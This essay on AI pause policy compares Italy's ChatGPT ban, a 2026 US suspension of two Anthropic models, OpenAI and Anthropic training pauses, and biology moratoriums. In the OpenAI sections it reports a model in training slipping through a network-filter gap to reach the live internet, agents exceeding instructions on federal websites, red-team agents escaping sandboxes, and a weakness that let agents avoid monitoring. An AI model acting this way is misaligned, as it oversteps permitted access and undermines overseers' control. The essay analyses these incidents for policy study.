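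The suspicion that leading AI companies want regulation for their own benefit is harder to settle. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), David Sacks accused Anthropic in 2025 of "regulatory capture", meaning that a market leader gets rules written to protect itself. In October 2026, a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked, and an Anthropic lobbyist promised to revise it. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that real capture happens slowly and mostly behind closed doors, while people are arguing about AI rules in public. That is fair for the debate as a whole, but the leaked draft shows that some of the work on those rules happens in private.

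After an AI system escaped human control during testing, the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argued that developers should improve their test environments rather than pause. It said a pause would take away defenders' technological lead and eventually let attackers catch up. Huddleston (2026), also writing for Cato, argues in *No, AI Is Not About to End the World* that there are better ways to balance the risks than shutting down innovation. The argument about defenders is strongest against a long pause that binds only law-abiding developers. A delay of a few weeks would give attackers little time to catch up, and defenders could use it to fix the weaknesses that existing models have already found.

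Governments might gain power too, because somebody has to decide who may train or release a model. Belrose feared that the institutions needed to enforce a worldwide pause could make permanent tyranny more likely. No such institutions exist, but the US government has used a much smaller power.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. The authority said that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting people's data to train its models and did nothing to keep young children off the service, and it was concerned about a recent data leak. It then gave OpenAI a list of changes to make by the end of April. OpenAI restored access on April 28, after explaining its use of data more fully, giving people a way to object to it and adding an age check.

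Two economists at Monash University, David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, used the ban as a natural experiment. For *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), they collected data on the output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries who used GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They estimated the effect of the ban as a difference between two changes:

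effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (elsewhere after − elsewhere before)

Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that influenced programmers everywhere, such as a holiday. Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered.

The economists looked for workarounds by comparing Italy's Google searches and use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, with those of a weighted mix of other countries whose figures had tracked Italy's before the ban. Use of tools for getting round internet blocks rose significantly.

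These results could mean that programmers were less productive for two days and then found a way back to ChatGPT. But the study could not show whether the people who used the tools were the same people whose output recovered, and some programmers may have gone back to working as they had a few months earlier. Kreitmeir and Raschky later repeated the analysis with more than 36,000 GitHub users and got a more mixed result. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The 50% fall is therefore a poor guide to what people lose when a model becomes unavailable.

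The workarounds are easier to believe, because they were cheap and nobody was punishing users. They are good evidence that a single country is unlikely to keep its people from using a model that is available in a neighboring country. This evidence doesn't apply to a limit on training, because software that makes a laptop in Milan appear to be in Zurich can't provide 100,000 chips for a training run.

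Italy's ban is also a small counterexample to the fear that restrictions never end. The regulator named the changes it wanted, the company could make them in weeks, and the ban ended on time. A regulator would find it much harder to list the changes needed for a frontier model whose developers don't know how to align it.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic turned both models off for every customer. Its older models stayed available.

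Fable 5 had been on general release for only a few days. According to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026), the government said a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had found a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) adds that the order came ten days after President Trump set up a voluntary framework for vetting new models.

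On June 26 the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models, as Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports. Access began to return on July 1, 19 days after the order. Frenkel and Swanson's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models* reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The Commerce Department kept the right to reconsider. Neither side described any technical changes, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic fixed the flaw or officials decided it mattered less than they had thought.

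The shutdown probably helped Chinese developers only a little, though critics said it gave them valuable time. Nineteen days is short compared with a gap of six to eight months, and Chinese companies that train on the answers of American models also lost access to the newest ones. Moonshot released Kimi K3 that July, but it had almost certainly done most of the training before June 12.

The government's power grew more noticeably. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted the model off the market for Americans too and used export law to do it, in effect creating a licensing regime. OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Sam Altman said he had no objection to extensive safety testing, but added, "I just don’t like the idea of the government picking the customers," Reuters reports.

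The law professor Alan Rozenshtein calls the order a "standardless export letter" based on disputed facts and personality conflicts. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, after a dispute over the use of its AI in warfare, and Anthropic was suing over the label. It is hard to know how much that quarrel influenced the order, but without published standards, people have good reason to suspect that it did. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases if it does so through a fair and transparent legal process grounded in technical facts.

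*Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export controls*, a forum essay, points to another problem. Anthropic had drawn attention to Mythos's hacking abilities and put unusually strict limits on Fable, and the order then applied to Anthropic alone. If a company loses its product after warning people about it, its rivals have a reason to keep quiet. Companies don't seem to have gone quiet on a large scale, since both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed many incidents in the following months.

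The June order comes closest to what Leicht fears, a restriction that officials improvised and could end or renew as they liked. But it stopped the use of two finished models, and nobody had designed it to give safety researchers more time.

### Two companies that stopped their own training

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI model in training was using clues in a blog post to look for information about a person. It was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web. When its search tool returned irrelevant results, it tried to query other search engines and failed, then used a gap in the network's filters to reach a public chatbot. According to *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026), the training process correctly penalised this behaviour. But OpenAI had assumed in its safety case that the model could not reach the live internet.

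OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would not resume training that model. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The pause would last until OpenAI had confirmed that the gap was closed and testers had made further attempts to break out. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. It was the company's second halt in three months, and OpenAI said it expected to need more.

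OpenAI paused training of its frontier AI models for 11 days. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* describes how OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape its research environments. The agents found unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on October 1.

The agents found a way to exploit a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and this discovery helped people outside the company. The tool's developers had corrected the underlying error in February but did not release a new version until OpenAI reported the danger, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) explains.

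This is roughly the work the Cato Institute had recommended instead of pausing. OpenAI did it during a pause, which suggests that a developer can do both when the pause is short and the fault is known. It would have been reckless to keep running the same models in the same environment while checking whether they could get out.

But OpenAI wrote the test for ending its pause, judged whether it had passed, and announced the result on October 23, three weeks after training had restarted. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents avoid monitoring for hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. The pause also used up little of OpenAI's lead. It lasted 11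 days, less than a tenth of the four to six months that William Fithian estimated for training GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic's delay is longer and began without an incident. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic wants to improve security and alignment first, and says it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Smaller research projects continue. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers who had worked on making models more capable have moved to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees will follow. It also reports that Anthropic has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

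Anthropic says it is using the delay for safety work, which critics doubted companies would do. It is too early to say what the work has achieved. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei describes all his company's voluntary measures, including the 14-day wait, as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay had happened. No outsider saw the original schedule or will see when training starts. The company had already told investors about the delay in an October share filing, which listed it among the risks to the business. Meanwhile, Anthropic released new models in September and November. The post still accepts that Anthropic changed some part of its schedule, because a false statement in a share filing carries legal risk. Amodei says embedded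 evaluators have begun work at the company, and they could in principle confirm the dates.

Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI. The rise isn't good evidence that the market liked the delay, because MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares.

### Moratoriums in biology

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or let them make toxins. The other would put DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses into bacteria. They wanted the delay to last until researchers understood the hazards better or could stop the organisms from spreading, and they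 called for an international meeting.

About 150 people attended that meeting, held at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to restart most of the work, with precautions that grew stricter as the estimated risk rose. These included secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The moratorium had lasted seven months, and nobody is known to have broken it. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the precautions into rules for the research it funded, and later relaxed them as the feared hazards did not appear. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* credits Asilomar with doing much to keep research from outpacing the understanding of risk.

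Some of the side effects Belrose describes appeared under the rules that followed. In the late 1970s several teams were competing to make human insulin in bacteria. The rules required the most secure kind of laboratory for some work with human genes, so in 1978 Walter Gilbert's team from Harvard took its experiments to Porton Down, a British military research site. Genentech, a new Californian company, used a gene that chemists had built from scratch, which the rules did not cover, and made human insulin first.

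These examples include one clear case of relocation and one of a loophole. But Gilbert's team went abroad to find a more secure laboratory, not a country with laxer rules, and the loophole helped a start-up beat a famous university.

In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard is, also stopped the riskier experiments for three months and then extended the halt. It let them resume in February 1977 after a panel of residents recommended additional safeguards.

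The second moratorium covered a narrower subject and lasted longer. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for "gain-of-function" experiments reasonably expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or easier for mammals to catch through the air. It also asked researchers who already had funding to pause this work voluntarily. The moratorium affected 21 projects, and NIH later made exceptions for ten of them.

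Funding was to resume once the government had a policy for judging such experiments. Work by an advisory board and a commissioned study of the risks and benefits took up much of the next two years, and the pause ended in December 2017, after 38 months. From then on, a panel of experts had to review the most dangerous proposals before the government could fund them. Earlier, in January 2012, leading influenza researchers had announced a 60-day halt to some of their work on bird flu. That halt also overran, lasting about a year.

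The definition of what the pause covered was also disputed. In 2016 NIH staff asked EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit, whether its planned experiments with hybrid bat coronaviruses in Wuhan were covered by the pause. EcoHealth argued they were not, and NIH agreed, on condition that the researchers stop and report if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the original virus. Scientists still disagree about whether the work should have counted. That dispute is separate from the question of where Covid-19 came from, but the pandemic made the subject far more political. In May 2025 Trump ordered a new halt to federal funding for dangerous experiments of this kind.

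The most useful lesson for AI is probably the trouble over definitions. Officials had to predict what an experiment would produce, just as a regulator might have to predict whether a training run will produce a model that can deceive people or design weapons. A limit on compute doesn't require that prediction.

In other ways the comparison is weak. The virus pause worked by withholding public grants, which frontier AI companies don't need. Berg's moratorium covered a small community of scientists, two years before the biotechnology company Genentech was founded, while AI companies have billions of dollars at stake. Homeland Security Newswire argues that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. Biologists also found containment methods that worked well enough. AI developers use isolated computer environments for containment, but OpenAI's agents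 have escaped from theirs more than once.

### What became of promises to pause

A company that promises to pause in some future emergency gives up little when it makes the promise. Anthropic first promised to stop unilaterally in 2023, in its Responsible Scaling Policy. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies similarly pledged to define what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that level.

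Two leading companies have since loosened their policies. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic dropped its commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

That objection is reasonable against an open-ended promise, because a pause with no time limit could outlast a lead of a few months, but it is weaker against a promise of a short pause. Anthropic delayed its next model for at least six weeks anyway, and it could have replaced its old commitment with one that limited the length of any pause.

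*Same Song, New Ticker* describes another promise, Anthropic's pledge to slow down only if every competitor did the same, and predicts that one of them never would. Amodei now says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks the company would realise this and then stop. The promise includes no test for when to stop, and the people running the company's main project would have to decide that it is too dangerous.

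OpenAI and Anthropic have each paused alone since July 2026, when Axios reported a view among developers that no laboratory could risk doing so. The pauses were much shorter than the usual gap between the leading companies. OpenAI paused to fix a broken safeguard, and Anthropic to work through a list of security tasks. Neither said that a model had crossed a capability threshold. The companies have therefore been willing to stop when the competitive risk was small and they knew what to repair, but under competitive pressure they have not kept their promises to stop for as long as it takes.

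### Which predictions have come true

The evidence is strongest that restrictions lead to evasion and loopholes. Italians looked for ways around the block almost immediately, and biologists worked within definitions that left out synthetic genes and some hybrid viruses. Italy still got the changes it wanted from OpenAI, and the DNA rules still covered a great deal of research, so neither restriction was pointless. Anyone drafting a pause should expect people to test its definitions early and should make them easy to correct.

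Some restrictions also became politicised, though Belrose expected this mainly when a pause was due to be lifted. In June 2026 politics seems to have affected how the government imposed a restriction, and in virus research the dispute was most intense years after the pause had ended. None of these halts became permanent, but three of the biology cases lasted longer than first planned or were revived later. This partly supports Matthew Barnett's worry that pauses will be extended, although his examples of lasting bans come from other fields.

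Most of the evidence on concentration of power suggests that restrictions shift power to government. Officials took a company's best product off the market without published standards, and a competitor then accepted limits on its own launch. There is no sign yet that restrictions have shut out smaller AI companies, but Bellamy's fear is untested because there has been no industry-wide freeze. Whether researchers would relocate is also nearly untested, because an 11-day pause gives them little reason to emigrate.

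The AI cases are also far too short to reveal an overhang. At 7.5-fold growth a year, effective compute rises by about 6% in 11 days and about 26% in six weeks. A 6% jump would be too small to distinguish from the ordinary differences between one model and the next.

The risks of secret training programmes, conflict with a country that refuses to join, and a global enforcement body are even harder to judge, because no government has tried to stop frontier training across borders. The short pauses don't show that those risks are small. They also provide little evidence that a long pause would fail, because the companies that chose them controlled when they would end.
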